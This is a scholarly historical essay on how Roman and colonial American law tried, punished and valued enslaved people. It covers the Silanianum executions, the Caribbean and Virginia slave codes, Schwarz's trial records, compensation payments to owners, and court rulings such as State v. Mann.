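The best-supported explanation for surrender in Gaius's own day is that it limited the owner's loss, because Gaius gives this reason himself. Every account of the period before the Twelve Tables is a reconstruction, and D'Orazio calls his own account conjecture.

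Fathers once surrendered their children in the same way. Gaius reports that the two schools of Roman jurists disagreed about the ceremony. One school required the father to convey his son three times, because under the Twelve Tables a son left his father's power only after three conveyances. The other thought one conveyance was enough. Justinian abolished the practice, which had already fallen out of use. His textbook, in Moyle's translation, says that the surrender of slaves rests on "most excellent reason", but that in the case of children "the feeling of modern times has rightly rebelled against such inhumanity". It cites the father's anguish, which it supposes to be greater than the son's, and decency in the case of a daughter. From then on, victims sued sons personally, and only slaves and animals could still be surrendered.

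### Slaves on trial for public crimes

Murder, treason, adultery and forgery were public crimes, for which the court punished the offender and the owner could not pay instead. A decree of the Roman senate from AD 20 required an accusation against a slave to follow the same rule as one against a free person. The jurist Venuleius Saturninus reports the decree in Book 48 of the *Digest* (Scott's translation) and lists exceptions to the rule.

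Slaves could be charged under nearly every criminal statute. The exceptions were mostly statutes whose penalties they could not suffer. For example, the law on private violence confiscated a third of the offender's property, and a slave had none. Chief Justice Taney faced the same problem with Amy's fine in 1859. The statute on parricide covered the killing of parents, blood relatives and patrons. It did not extend to slaves, but judges punished them in the same way because, Venuleius wrote, "their nature is similar". The statute on outrage did not apply to slaves either, but a judge could give them a harsher penalty than the statutory one. For minor offences, a governor had free people beaten with rods and slaves scourged.

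A slave could be defended in these trials, usually by his master or a lawyer his master appointed. If the master did nothing and the court acquitted the slave, the master still owned him. A slave on a capital charge needed a guarantor, who could be a stranger, to ensure that he appeared in court. Without one, he went to the public prison and had to defend himself from there. If his master had been away or too poor to give security at the time, but later offered it, Papinian thought it too harsh to keep the slave in prison.

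Public law also allowed a few proceedings involving slaves that private law did not. A master could not sue his own slave, but he could prosecute him for adultery. Slaves who accused someone of driving up the price of food were entitled to a hearing, because the food supply mattered to everyone.

Procedure was most unequal in the use of torture, from which free people of good status were largely exempt. The *Digest* devotes a separate title to torture. The emperor Hadrian instructed judges to torture slaves only when there was already strong evidence against the accused and only the slaves' confession seemed to be missing. Ulpian warned that the results were unreliable, since some people could endure any pain and others would tell any lie to avoid it, but neither he nor Hadrian proposed ending the practice.

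### The household of a murdered master

In AD 10 the senate passed the *senatus consultum Silanianum*. When someone murdered a slaveholder, the authorities had to torture the slaves who had been under the same roof and execute those who had failed to help. Nobody could open the victim's will until this was done. Ulpian explained that no house would be safe unless slaves had to risk their lives to protect their masters from both outsiders and members of the household. In AD 57 the senate extended the punishment to slaves freed in the victim's will who had stayed in the house.

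Four years later a slave killed Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city of Rome. The historian Tacitus gives two possible motives in his *Annals*: Pedanius had agreed a price for the man's freedom and then refused to free him, or the two were rivals for a lover. By old custom, all 400 slaves in the house had to die. A crowd gathered to protect them, and some senators also thought the penalty excessive.

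Gaius Cassius Longinus, a leading jurist whose opinions on noxal surrender are cited in the *Digest*, argued for carrying out the executions. In Tacitus's account, he asks who will be safe in a small household if 400 slaves could not protect Pedanius. He admits that innocent people will die, and compares the executions to decimation, in which one in ten soldiers of a defeated army was chosen by lot and killed, brave men as well as cowards. He says that every great exemplary punishment involves some injustice to individuals, but that the public benefit outweighs it. Tacitus probably composed the speech himself, as ancient historians usually did, so it is better evidence of how a Roman could defend the custom than of what Cassius said.

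The senate voted for execution. When people with stones and torches blocked the way, the emperor Nero lined the route with soldiers and had the 400 put to death. One senator also proposed deporting the freedmen who had lived in the house, but Nero refused.

Under the decree, each slave was supposed to die for his or her own failure to help. Cassius gave up that justification when he conceded that some of the 400 were innocent, and Tacitus says that most of them undoubtedly were. That left deterrence as the justification, since a threat of this kind makes slaves watch one another whether or not any particular slave is guilty.

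Later jurists again paid some attention to individual fault. They took "under the same roof" to mean close enough to hear a cry for help, and they excused slaves who were locked in, too ill to act or below the age of puberty. These texts date from well after AD 61, so they cannot show that anyone in Pedanius's house was excused on these grounds. Some rulings were still harsh. Hadrian ordered the execution of an enslaved woman who had been in the bedroom when a killer attacked her mistress, and who had kept quiet because the killer had threatened to kill her if she called out. He reasoned that the threat itself proved she could have shouted, and that other slaves must not think they could put their own safety first.

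## Slave codes and slave courts: statutes and trial records

The assembly of Barbados complained in 1661 that English law gave no guidance on governing slaves, so it wrote a slave code, with crimes and courts for enslaved people alone. The University of Maryland's *Barbados Slave Code* notes that the only surviving copies date from 1667, after two amendments. Legislators in Jamaica, Antigua and South Carolina drew heavily on the Barbados code. France issued the *Code Noir* for its Caribbean colonies in 1685, and Virginia set up separate courts for slaves in 1692.

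### Barbados, the French colonies and South Carolina

The Barbados slave code required a constable to whip any slave who struck a Christian. For a second offence, the constable also had to slit the slave's nose and burn his face, and for a third, the governor and council could order a harsher punishment. The code excused a slave who struck someone in defence of his owner's family or goods, but it made no exception for self-defence.

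Two justices and three landowners tried slaves for murder, burglary, robbery and arson, and ordered the execution of those they convicted. The assembly denied slaves a jury because it thought people of their condition did not deserve one. For lesser thefts and injuries to livestock, the code's procedure was similar to Roman noxal surrender. The court ordered the owner to compensate the victim. If the owner refused, the court had the slave whipped and then gave the slave to the victim permanently.

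According to the preamble, the law would protect slaves as it protected other goods, and somewhat further because they were human beings. In practice, this meant a set of clothes once a year and a fine of 3,000 pounds of sugar for an owner who killed his own slave out of cruelty. A landowner who kept too few white servants faced the same fine. If a slave died while being punished, nobody was liable.

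The *Code Noir* treated enslaved defendants more like free ones. Under Article 32, the ordinary judges tried them with the same formalities as free people, and they could appeal to the colony's Sovereign Council. Article 33 imposed death on a slave who struck his master or mistress in the face or drew blood. Slaves had far less standing in other roles. Article 31 barred them from suing or being sued and left their owners to seek redress for injuries done to them. Article 30 barred them as witnesses, although judges could use their statements to understand other evidence. However, Article 26 let them complain to the royal prosecutor if their owners starved or abused them.

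South Carolina's act of 1712 adopted the Barbados court and punished repeated escapes with increasingly severe mutilation. Smith and Lockley, in *Acts Relating to Slaves*, note that the act made many offences capital, and that the legislature had to weigh exemplary punishment against the cost of killing valuable slaves. As a compromise, the act of 1740 allowed a court that condemned several slaves together to spare some of them if it executed at least one as an example. The court could not spare anyone convicted of killing a white person.

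The legislature passed the 1740 act after the Stono Rebellion of 1739, in which about 20 white people and at least 100 slaves died, according to *The South Carolina Slave Code, 1740*, a university teaching edition. The preamble to *An Act for the Better Ordering and Governing Negroes and Other Slaves* lists keeping slaves in "due subjection and obedience" as one purpose. The act required death for a slave who struck a white person for the third time or seriously wounded one even once. If the slave had acted on his owner's orders and in the owner's defence, the act excused him and held the owner answerable. Roman jurists had disagreed about slaves who obeyed criminal orders, but South Carolina settled the matter only for orders to defend the owner.

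The act remained the basis of slavery in South Carolina until 1865, according to *Slave Codes* in the South Carolina Encyclopedia. O'Neall's 1848 digest, *Negro Law of South Carolina*, still began with the act's first section.

| | Court for serious crimes | Slaves as witnesses | Appeal | Killing a slave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados, 1661 | Two justices, three landowners | A slave's confession could help convict a person who had lured him away | None provided | Fine for a cruel killing |
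| *Code Noir*, 1685 | Ordinary judges | Only to clarify other evidence | To the Sovereign Council | Criminal prosecution |
| Virginia, 1705 | Local men chosen by the governor | None until 1723, then in slaves' capital trials | None provided | No crime if the slave resisted correction and died |
| South Carolina, 1740 | Justices and landowners | Without oath, in trials of slaves | None provided | Fine |

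### Virginia: servants who could complain and slaves who could not

Before 1692 Virginia tried slaves for capital crimes in its central court or before special bodies. The legislature found this slow and expensive, and the act in *Laws of Virginia, April 1692* moved the trials to the counties, where they were held without juries. The act's stated aims were to frighten other slaves out of committing similar crimes and to make them "vigorously proceed in their labours".

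The code of 1705 denied slaves a legal remedy that it gave to servants. White indentured servants also worked under compulsion for a master who could whip them, but *An act concerning Servants and Slaves*, as published by Encyclopedia Virginia, required justices of the peace to hear the complaints of all servants, "not being slaves", about food, clothing and punishment. After a second justified complaint, the court could order the servant's sale to someone else.

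The duties were extensive. A slave who left the plantation without a written pass, or who carried a club, received twenty lashes. Any Black or Indian person, enslaved or free, who raised a hand against a white Christian received thirty lashes, and the accuser's oath was sufficient proof. If a slave ran away and hid in the woods, two justices could issue a proclamation ordering him to surrender. If he stayed out after it was read at a church door, anyone could lawfully kill him.

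The code also required parish clerks to read it aloud at church doors twice a year so that neither servants nor slaves could plead ignorance. The legislators therefore expected enslaved people to understand the law and adjust their conduct to it.

Another act of 1705, printed in *Laws of Virginia, October 1705*, declared Black people incapable of being witnesses "in any cases whatsoever". This soon caused trouble for slaveholders, and in the preamble to the act of 1723, reproduced in Encyclopedia Virginia, the legislature complained of secret plots known only to people whose evidence the courts could not accept. The act therefore allowed Black and Indian people to testify, but only in the capital trials of slaves, where their evidence could help to convict or occasionally clear the accused. Before a witness who was not a Christian spoke, the presiding justice had to warn him that if he lied,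 he would have both ears nailed to the pillory and cut off and would receive thirty-nine lashes. The court could impose this punishment without a further trial.

### Mary Aggie's trial

Around 1730, a court of oyer and terminer in York County tried an enslaved woman named Mary Aggie for theft. In *The Shape of the Shackles*, a chapter of his book on Virginia's slave trials, Schwarz (1988) explains how her case changed the law.

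Under the act of 1723, the sheriff held an accused slave in the county jail and notified the governor, who commissioned local men, usually justices of the peace, to hear the case. They read the charge publicly at the courthouse. Earlier acts had required a confession, two witnesses, or one witness supported by strong circumstantial evidence. By Mary Aggie's time the oath of a single credible witness was enough, and so was Black testimony if the circumstances persuaded the justices. Her owner could appear in her defence, but only to dispute the facts, because the acts of 1705 and 1723 forbade owners to challenge errors of form, such as a badly drafted indictment.

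The justices convicted Mary Aggie. Lieutenant Governor William Gooch knew she was a professed Christian and thought she should be able to plead benefit of clergy. This plea had once protected priests from execution by lay courts, but by then English courts allowed it to ordinary people convicted of certain felonies for the first time. The judges of Virginia's General Court were divided over whether a slave could use it. Gooch referred the question to the law officers of the English Crown, who agreed with him. His council spared her life on condition that she be sold out of the colony.

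In 1732 the legislature let slaves use the plea, but for fewer crimes than white people could. It excluded manslaughter, burglary at night, and daytime burglary of goods worth more than five shillings. In the same act it let Black people testify only in capital trials of slaves, calling them "of such base and corrupt natures" that their word was unreliable. Schwarz attributes the contrast to slaveholders' interests, since a successful plea saved an owner's property, while Black testimony against white people could only cause trouble.

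Few defendants had a powerful official on their side, as Mary Aggie did, but some later had a lawyer. In August 1775 a young attorney named Luther Martin represented Dick, an enslaved man charged in Accomack County Court with illegally preparing medicines. Dick pleaded not guilty and won a postponement, and the king's attorney dropped the case in November. Owners increasingly sent lawyers to defend the people they enslaved in these years, as they did to protect their other property.

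The courts also began to consider excuses. In 1785 the Henrico County court dropped a murder charge against a man named Will because he had been "a Lunatic" at the time. Schwarz found no other such judgment in a slave's trial.

Legislators gradually made death sentences harder to impose. From 1772 a death sentence required the votes of at least four justices, who also had to be a majority, and from 1786 it required a unanimous court. All five justices must therefore have agreed to hang James and Benjamin Coot in 1791 for breaking into a corn house. The reforms had less effect than their wording suggests. Courts condemned more than seventeen slaves between March and December 1772, twice as many as in the same months of 1771, although the planter Landon Carter complained that the 1772 act would make hanging almost impossible.

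After sentencing, a slave's only hope was clemency from the governor. Full pardons became much more common in the 1780s. From 1801 the governor and council could have a condemned slave transported instead of hanged, whether or not the justices recommended it.

### Different crimes, different penalties

In 1692 Virginia had little need for a separate list of capital crimes for slaves, because English law already prescribed death for many offences, whoever committed them. The new courts were to sentence slaves under English law, so the main inequality lay in the trial. The act of 1723 then made it a capital offence for more than five slaves to plot a rebellion or a murder, and barred them from pleading benefit of clergy. In 1748 the legislature prescribed death for a slave's third conviction for stealing hogs, although Schwarz found no court that passed such a sentence.

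The gap became much wider after the Revolution, mainly because Virginia reformed the law for free people but not for slaves. In 1796 it abolished the death penalty for free people except for first-degree murder, and in 1800 it opened a penitentiary for them. The same courts without juries could still sentence slaves to death for many felonies. In an 1856 survey that Schwarz cites, the legal writer George Stroud counted more than sixty offences for which Virginia could execute a slave but no white person. The total is high partly because the law divided crimes into narrow categories, and seventeen of the offences were kinds of arson. Even so, a slave could be hanged for burglary, while a white person convicted of the same crime went to prison.

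Louisiana, with its French and Spanish legal heritage, showed the same inequality. Schafer (1986), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, found that the state defined more acts as crimes when slaves committed them, and often punished slaves more severely. Schafer concluded that the law held slaves even more responsible than white people. Unlike Virginia, Louisiana allowed appeals to its supreme court, but owners brought them, seeking redress or reimbursement, and usually lost.

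### Four thousand trials

Schwarz assembled records of more than 4,000 trials of enslaved people in Virginia between 1705 and 1865. He worked mainly from county court order books and minute books, supplemented by the governors' papers and the state's files on condemned slaves. His totals below count victims for killings and defendants in most other rows.

| Offence, according to the courts | Number |
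|---|---|
| Theft and other property crimes | about 1,277 |
| White people killed | at least 199 |
| Other slaves killed | 98 |
| Free Black people killed | 14 |
| Poisoning, actual or feared | 160 |
| Arson against white people | 149 |
| Physical attacks on white people | more than 211 |
| Plotting or raising a rebellion | more than 181 |

Theft was by far the most common offence, but it became less likely to lead to hanging. Of the death sentences Schwarz found from before 1785, 56 per cent were for property crimes, including arson, and 25 per cent were for crimes against persons. Among the slaves Virginia hanged from 1785 onwards, the shares were 13 and 69 per cent. The comparison is inexact because the earlier figures count death sentences, and Schwarz could confirm an execution in only about a quarter of those cases. He could not make a similar count for free defendants because the colonial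 General Court's records were destroyed and the state later spread free people's trials among many courts.

Schwarz regards even convicted defendants as "morally innocent unless proved guilty beyond the shadow of a doubt", and says he has not tried to prove anyone guilty. By "slave crime" he means only conduct that broke the slave code and normally led to prosecution. This is the right starting point, because these courts had no juries and could convict on the testimony of one witness. But he departs from it in his preface, where he states that the people the courts convicted "killed" at least 199 white people, and so treats the verdicts as correct.

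The likelihood of conviction also depended on the charge. Until the 1840s a slave accused of rape had little chance of acquittal, and a quick trial often left no time for contrary evidence to emerge. A slave accused of poisoning had a better chance, since poisoning was hard to prove and the justices knew the governor might review the case.

Changes in the law affected the figures too. In 1832, after Nat Turner's revolt, Virginia made it a capital crime for a slave to assault a white person with intent to kill. The state executed or transported 23 slaves for this offence in the 1830s, 22 in the 1840s and 56 in the 1850s. Schwarz connects the rise to the abolition of benefit of clergy, which had let judges avoid the full penalty. The increase alone therefore does not show that slaves had become more violent.

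Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder, doubted that the law of property bound slaves. He wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* that just laws must give rights in return for duties, and he asked whether a slave might "justifiably take a little from one, who has taken all from him". Schwarz objects that this makes the slave's conduct depend on the white man's wrong. Many enslaved people had their own moral rules about theft, and some treated taking from an owner differently from taking from another slave.

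### Punishment outside the courts

Most offences never came before a magistrate. The Barbados code left thefts of goods worth less than twelve pence to the owner, and everywhere owners and overseers whipped people for acts that were not crimes. Richard Eppes, a Virginia physician and planter, wrote in 1852 that punishment was the worst feature of slavery. About three months later, after his wife and newborn daughter had died, he whipped a man named George for failing to bring milk for his morning coffee. Eppes later called himself "reckless and miserable" in that period, but George had no legal protection against him.

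Owners could also sell people away from their families without giving anyone a reason. Some churches disciplined their enslaved members as well. One Baptist church in Henrico County expelled about 24 per cent of its Black members and 16 per cent of its white members, although at another church the rates were almost equal.

Trial records therefore mainly cover acts that owners could not or would not deal with themselves. Virginia encouraged owners to bring serious cases forward by compensating them for slaves it executed. Schwarz thinks public trials may have given slaves some protection from arbitrary punishment at home, though not consistently.

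White clerks wrote the records for courts run by slaveholders. They noted what those courts needed and seldom explained why a defendant had acted. Schwarz points out that people brought from Africa knew other laws and courts, which must have influenced how they saw the slave codes and courts, but almost no evidence survives of what they thought. Interviews with former slaves preserve some later opinions, including one interviewee's recollection that "the white man was the slave's jail."

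## Treasury records: paying slaveholders for executed and transported slaves

In March 1840 a court in Greensville County, Virginia, sentenced two enslaved people, Arena and Jim, to hang for plotting to poison their owners with ground glass. The court also valued Arena at $375 and Jim at $700, because Virginia paid slaveholders for the people it condemned. In *Subversion or Cultural Hegemony?*, Gurza Lavalle reconstructs the case from the governor's papers.

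The state's auditor handled these claims. Virginia Memory's *Record Types*, a guide to the state library's records on slavery, lists valuations, death warrants, sheriffs' certificates and receipts among the surviving papers. They match the steps of the procedure, in which a court convicted the slave and fixed a value, a sheriff carried out the hanging and certified it, and the treasury paid the owner. Historians can use these papers to check whether an execution took place.

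Payments to owners depended on the slave's market value, whatever the crime. After the authorities discovered Gabriel's plan for a slave revolt around Richmond in 1800, the court clerk Adam Craig reported the values of four condemned men to the governor in *Valuation of Slaves Sentenced to Death*: $400 for Jack Ditcher, £110 for Lewis, £80 for King and £45 for Watt. At Virginia's rate of six shillings to the dollar, Watt's £45 came to $150, less than half the value of Ditcher or Lewis. In 1823 the state paid Bushrod Washington, a United States Supreme Court justice and George Washington's nephew, only $50 for Hannah, whom it had executed for trying to poison a family in Fairfax County. Most payments in those years were between $350 and $500, so Hannah was probably old.

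### The compensation laws

In October 1669, an English colony in the Caribbean passed an act requiring the treasury to pay the owners of executed slaves, with two impartial men setting each slave's value. The legislators feared that poor owners would otherwise hide capital crimes to avoid the loss, according to the text of *An Act for publique recompence To the masters of Slaves* (Laws of Enslavement and Freedom in the Anglo-Atlantic World, 2023). An owner who took part in a slave's crime, or who heard of it and failed to report it within twenty-four hours, lost the payment and could face a fine, prison, mutilation or death.

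Article 40 of the *Code Noir* of 1685 compensated only owners who had denounced the slave themselves and had no part in the crime. Two leading residents set the slave's value before the execution, and officials raised the money through a levy on slaveholders for each taxable slave.

Virginia began paying slaveholders in 1705, also to stop them from concealing slaves' crimes, Schwarz explains. An act of 1792 covered slaves who died before the sheriff could hang them. A later act, summarized in Salisbury University's *Record #41 from Laws and Legislation Related to Slavery and Free Blacks*, required each justice to estimate what the slave would bring at a public sale if the buyers knew of the crime. The state then paid the average of the estimates.

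North Carolina capped each payment, and by the late eighteenth century the maximum was £80. Equal Justice Initiative's *White Enslavers Receive Money for Execution of Enslaved Black People* counts 86 executions for which the colony, and later the state, compensated owners between 1734 and 1786. On 18 January 1771, the assembly approved nearly £1,000 for the deaths of thirteen people, an average of about £75 each, so most of the owners must have received the maximum or close to it. An owner who enslaved someone valued at much more than £80 still had a financial reason to hide that person's crime.

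Kentucky's statute of 1852 required an owner seeking payment to present a copy of the court record and the sheriff's certificate of death. The treasury paid nothing for slaves brought into the state illegally or only being taken through it. Curtis follows one case under this law in *Acquainted with the Value of Slaves*. In April 1863 a court in Hickman County convicted three runaways, John, Elijah and James, of burning down a house. Two physicians and a farmer valued them at $1,060, $800 and $1,140. The jury recommended life imprisonment, but twenty-five residents asked the governor to let the men hang, and he agreed. The auditor's report for that year confirms that the state paid both owners in full. Witnesses had seen the three men with a Union regiment, so their owners might never have recovered them alive.

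### Why governments paid

The best-documented reason for paying owners was to discourage them from concealing slaves' crimes. The legislators of 1669 stated this reason, and both their act and the *Code Noir* denied payment to owners who failed to report. An owner who learned of a crime could whip the slave at home or sell him to a distant buyer who knew nothing about it. Compensation reduced the money an owner lost if the slave was prosecuted instead.

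Compensation could also make prosecution too attractive. Schwarz observes that an owner could let the government execute a troublesome slave and pay for the loss. Virginia reduced this temptation by telling justices to value the slave as a known offender, but this gave owners more reason to sell the slave quietly instead.

Legislators may also have thought it fair to share the cost of a punishment meant to protect all white people. Under the *Code Noir*, only slaveholders shared this cost, through a kind of compulsory insurance. Kentucky paid from its general treasury, and Curtis concludes that white people who owned no slaves also helped to sustain slavery. Curtis is right about who paid, but that does not establish why the legislature adopted the rule.

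The third explanation is that owners had a right to compensation when the government destroyed their property. Taney later had to consider in Amy's case whether punishing a slave took property from the owner. The early payments were not constitutionally required. Stohler's *Slavery and Just Compensation in American Constitutionalism* reports that no state on the South Atlantic coast had a compensation clause in its constitution before Virginia's convention of 1830. By then Virginia had been paying for executed slaves for 125 years. Stohler argues that slaveholders who expected to control the government avoided such clauses because opponents might use them to buy out slavery, as Congress did in Washington, D.C., in 1862.

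North Carolina's maximum payment is also hard to reconcile with a right to full value. Slaveholders wanted their property protected, but they obtained these payments through legislatures they dominated, which could attach any conditions.

### Selling a convict instead of hanging one

Virginia had sometimes spared a condemned slave on condition that the slave be sold elsewhere, as it did with Mary Aggie. In January 1801, a few months after Gabriel's plan was discovered, the legislature gave the governor and council a general power to do this. Encyclopedia Virginia's *An ACT to empower the governor to transport slaves condemned* (2020) prints the law. The buyer had to post a bond of $500 for each slave and promise to take the slave out of the United States. A transported slave who returned to Virginia would be hanged under the original sentence. Owners received the same payment as for an execution.

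The act also required courts to record the testimony for and against every slave they convicted of a capital crime and to send a copy to the governor, who could then read it before deciding whether to spare the convicted person.

Two lists from 1840 together show how much the state stood to save. One gives the courts' valuations of convicts waiting in the penitentiary, including Arena and Jim. The other gives the prices that Dickinson, a Richmond auctioneer, thought the state could get for them.

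| Convict | Court's valuation, owed to the owner | Dickinson's estimate | Net cost if sold at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur, 18 | $1,000 | $650 | $350 |
| Phil, 25 | $1,500 | $650 | $850 |
| Arena, 40 | $375 | $250 | $125 |
| Malinda, 20 | $150 | $500 | Gain of $350 |

If Virginia hanged Arthur, it would pay his owner $1,000 and recover nothing. Selling him for $650 would reduce the treasury's loss to $350, plus the cost of keeping him in prison. Dickinson valued Malinda at more than the court did, for no stated reason. For the thirteen people whose names appear exactly once on each list, the courts' valuations total $10,225 and Dickinson's total $7,225, so the state could hope to recover about 71 per cent of what it owed their owners.

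In a letter of 1 September, Dickinson valued fourteen healthy young men at $550 each, about $100 less than in his August list, because any buyer would have trouble reselling them. He noted that whipping had badly scarred some of them and complained that a blacksmith's scars were "a great eyesore". Two of the convicts had been waiting since 1838.

The slave trader William H. Williams then bought twenty-seven of the convicts through an agent and shipped them south. A Fairfax County court had condemned one of them, Alfred, for his part in an attack on a slave patrol. The mayor of Alexandria suspected that Williams meant to sell the convicts inside the United States and warned the governor. Louisiana prosecuted Williams in 1841 for importing convict slaves, and he stood trial three times in New Orleans. He claimed that he was only passing through on the way to Texas, then a separate country (Forret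 2020, *State v. Williams*). Louisiana meanwhile profited from the convicts' labour, and ten of them entered its penitentiary in 1845 (Forret 2020, *The Louisiana State Penitentiary*).

By the 1850s few foreign buyers remained. Britain and France had abolished slavery in their Caribbean colonies, Florida had joined the United States, and the states of the Deep South objected to receiving Virginia's convicts. Schwarz says transportation was losing the state considerable money. It still cost less than hanging, because the state paid owners the same amount either way and a hanging brought in nothing. In 1858 the legislature let the governor put convicts to work for the state on public projects instead of selling them.

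Kentucky also sold convicts. In 1862 its legislature authorized the governor to pardon Jordan and Abner, two enslaved men serving life sentences for manslaughter, on condition that they return to slavery. Curtis reports that both men agreed, although they could not choose their buyers. The state auctioned them at a courthouse door and kept the proceeds.

### Reconciling the counts

Schwarz counts 555 slaves whom Virginia courts condemned to death from 1706 to 1784, but he could confirm the hanging of only 131. He also counts 628 whom the state hanged from 1785 to 1865, and he verified all of these hangings, partly from the treasury's cash journal. The two counts cannot be added to get total executions because the first is of death sentences.

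He counts 454 people hanged and at least 983 exiled between 1801 and 1865, or 1,437 in all. Gurza Lavalle, using tables from a later book by Schwarz, reports about 1,467 death sentences and 974 commutations between 1800 and 1865. The starting date probably explains part of the difference, since a count from 1800 would include the men hanged that autumn for joining Gabriel's plan.

Schwarz's total of 983 exiles probably includes people who never left Virginia and laboured there for the state. He writes that Virginia had deported nearly 900 people by 1858, and he found at least fourteen more deportations in 1864 and 1865, which still leaves the total well short of 983. In Gurza Lavalle's count, governors commuted the sentences of 974 people, and 86 of them went to forced labour on public works, which leaves 888 for transportation. On either count, about two-thirds of those condemned after 1800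 escaped hanging.

North Carolina's 86 is a count of compensated executions, so it leaves out any for which the owner received nothing.

### Why Virginia spared so many

The chance of a reprieve depended heavily on the crime. Courts condemned 512 slaves for theft, arson and other property crimes between 1800 and 1865, and the state hanged 44 of them, fewer than 9 per cent. Gurza Lavalle's totals imply that it hanged up to 449 of the 955 condemned for all other crimes, or 47 per cent. Governors generally reserved hanging for offences that also carried the death penalty for white people.

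Money was plainly one motive for transportation, and it seems to have been enough in South Carolina, which turned to transportation in 1714 because executions were costing it too much. This was long before abolitionists pressured slaveholders. Virginia, however, paid for executions for almost a century before it passed a transportation law. If its governors had cared only about the treasury, they would have sold nearly everyone they could, including people convicted of murder.

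Owners also had no financial reason to prefer transportation to execution, since they received the same sum for both. Gurza Lavalle criticizes historians who assume that owners asked for mercy to protect their investment. Arena's owner, David Brodnax, was the man she had supposedly planned to poison, yet he travelled to Richmond to plead for her life, even though Virginia would have paid him $375 whether she was executed or transported.

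Gurza Lavalle also points to a wider change in attitudes to punishment. By the 1790s educated Virginians increasingly disliked mutilation and public hanging. They preferred transporting slaves to putting them in the state's new penitentiary, because they thought that prison meant little to someone already unfree and that Black prisoners would degrade the white ones. Gabriel's plan then left the state with dozens of alleged conspirators, some of doubtful guilt, whom it would have been unpleasant and expensive to hang.

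The historian Eugene Genovese offered a more political explanation in *Roll, Jordan, Roll*, his study of American slavery. He argued that far-sighted slaveholders understood that fairer trials and milder punishments would make slavery look legitimate, both to others and to themselves. They had to persuade sceptical slaveholders that humane treatment would strengthen the system. He called this the hegemonic function of the law, meaning that the law helped a ruling class govern by consent as well as by force.

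The case of an enslaved man named Creed fits this explanation well. An Amelia County court sentenced him to death in 1835 for breaking into a store and stealing $200. Nearly a hundred residents, including the storekeeper, described themselves as a people who loved mercy and asked the governor to pardon him, which he did.

Gurza Lavalle objects that the theory is circular. If a hanging upholds slavery by terror and a reprieve upholds it by appearing merciful, no decision a governor made could count against the theory. The theory also hides how bitterly slaveholders disagreed. In 1830 residents of Amelia and a neighbouring county begged the governor to hang a man named Sam for burning his owner's tobacco barn, because they thought frequent reprieves had left slaves with no fear of the law. The governor had him transported. After Arena and Jim were spared hanging, residents of Greensville held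 public meetings to condemn the decision.

Some petitioners for mercy seemed troubled by the trials themselves. Thirty people in Greensville wrote that a court would not have convicted a person of another colour on the evidence against Arena and Jim. In Powhatan County in 1844, a court sentenced a man named Henry to hang for instigating a fire, although the confessions in the case had been extracted by force. One of the justices, William Ligon, later told the governor that he regretted his vote and would suffer great anguish if Henry died. Gurza Lavalle considers such appeals potentially subversive because they held slavery to standards of justice it could not meet.

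The dispute became public in 1852, when Governor Joseph Johnson commuted the death sentence of Jordan Hatcher, an enslaved worker in a Richmond tobacco factory. Hatcher had struck his overseer once with an iron poker during a whipping, and the overseer died the next day. Johnson explained that a white man who had done the same would not have been guilty of murder. A crowd gathered at his mansion to jeer, and an opposition newspaper accused him of telling slaves that they could kill their masters rather than submit to punishment. Johnson retreated, declaring that a slave had no rights against a master or the master's agent, but he did not reverse the commutation.

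The charge of circularity is convincing. The evidence that mercy endangered slavery is weaker, because petitioners wrote what they hoped would move a governor, and Johnson's critics had just lost an election to him. Gurza Lavalle accepts that leniency alone could not have ended slavery. The petitions do show that some white Virginians, including slaveholders, had real doubts about hanging a slave on poor evidence, and Genovese's theory gives those doubts too little weight.

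It is also questionable how lenient transportation was. Governor Henry Wise said in 1857 that it was no real punishment, but Schwarz points out that he never asked the people he sent away. After Britain abolished slavery in its Caribbean colonies, traders sold a growing number of Virginia's convicts in the Deep South. Owners were already sending thousands of people there who had committed no crime, often separating them from their families. Supporters of hanging asked how the same fate could be sufficient punishment for trying to kill a master.

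## Court opinions and political argument: did punishing slaves as persons undermine slavery?

Opponents of slavery argued that slave states admitted the humanity of enslaved people whenever they put one on trial. The argument has five steps:

1. Only a rational being can commit a crime.
2. The law punishes enslaved people for crimes.
3. The law therefore concedes that enslaved people are rational beings.
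4. Rational beings have rights.
5. The law therefore concedes that enslaved people have rights.

Southern judges rarely disputed the first three steps. They disputed the fourth, which they could do because "rights" is ambiguous. If it means moral rights, which people have regardless of what a legislature enacts, the argument is a moral objection to slavery that gives a court nothing to enforce. If it means legal rights, the fourth step is a claim about existing law, and legislators had written the slave codes largely to make that claim false. A few judges still argued that because enslaved people were liable for crimes, they were entitled to some legal protection.

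### A murder in Mississippi

In 1821 Mississippi's supreme court had to decide whether killing a slave could be murder. Isaac Jones, a white man, had killed an enslaved man he did not know. The victim's name has not survived. After the verdict Jones's lawyers asked the court to withhold judgment. They relied heavily on Roman law, which had once given masters the power of life and death over slaves.

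In *State v. Jones*, Judge Joshua Clarke held that killing a slave was murder. He wrote that the law regarded slaves as capable of crime, and that this "can only be upon the principle, that they are men and rational beings". If a slave could commit murder and be executed for it, he asked, why was it not murder to kill a slave?

Clarke did not strictly need this argument. The common law defined murder as the malicious killing of a "reasonable creature" under the king's peace. Clarke took the phrase to mean any human being, since killing a lunatic or an unborn child was also murder. So the victim only had to be human, whether or not he could have committed a crime himself.

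Clarke also wrote that a slave was "still a human being" and kept any right that legislation had not expressly taken away. No Mississippi statute gave anyone power over a slave's life, so the slave kept the right to life. The master kept his right to the slave's labour because statute law provided for it.

Clarke had been hostile to slavery before this case. Robertson recounts in *A Different Kind of Bicentennial Looms* that in 1818 Clarke upheld the freedom of three people whose owner had kept them in territory where federal law banned slavery. Clarke wrote that reason and the laws of nature condemned slavery, which could exist only through legislation. The sheriff hanged Jones on 27 July 1821. According to Robertson, Mississippi's courts retreated in the 1830s and were inconsistent for the next twenty-five years.

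### Lydia and Will in North Carolina

North Carolina had faced the same question earlier. In *State v. Boon* (1801), one judge called a slave "a reasonable creature" whose killing could be murder, but the court held the statute too uncertain to support a death sentence. The legislature clarified the law in stages, and from 1817 killing a slave carried the same degrees of guilt as other homicides. This did not settle how far the law limited nonfatal violence against slaves.

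In 1828 the guardian of an orphan named Elizabeth Jones hired out Lydia, a woman Jones owned, to John Mann for a year. When Mann began to punish Lydia for a small offence, she ran, and he shot and wounded her. The trial judge told the jury that because Mann had only hired Lydia, he was guilty if the punishment was cruel and disproportionate. The jury convicted him of assault and battery. Judge Thomas Ruffin reversed the conviction in 1829 in *State v. Mann* (reprinted by NC Anchor). He held that a hirer had an owner's authority for the term of the hire, and that an owner committed no crime by beating his own slave unless a statute forbade it.

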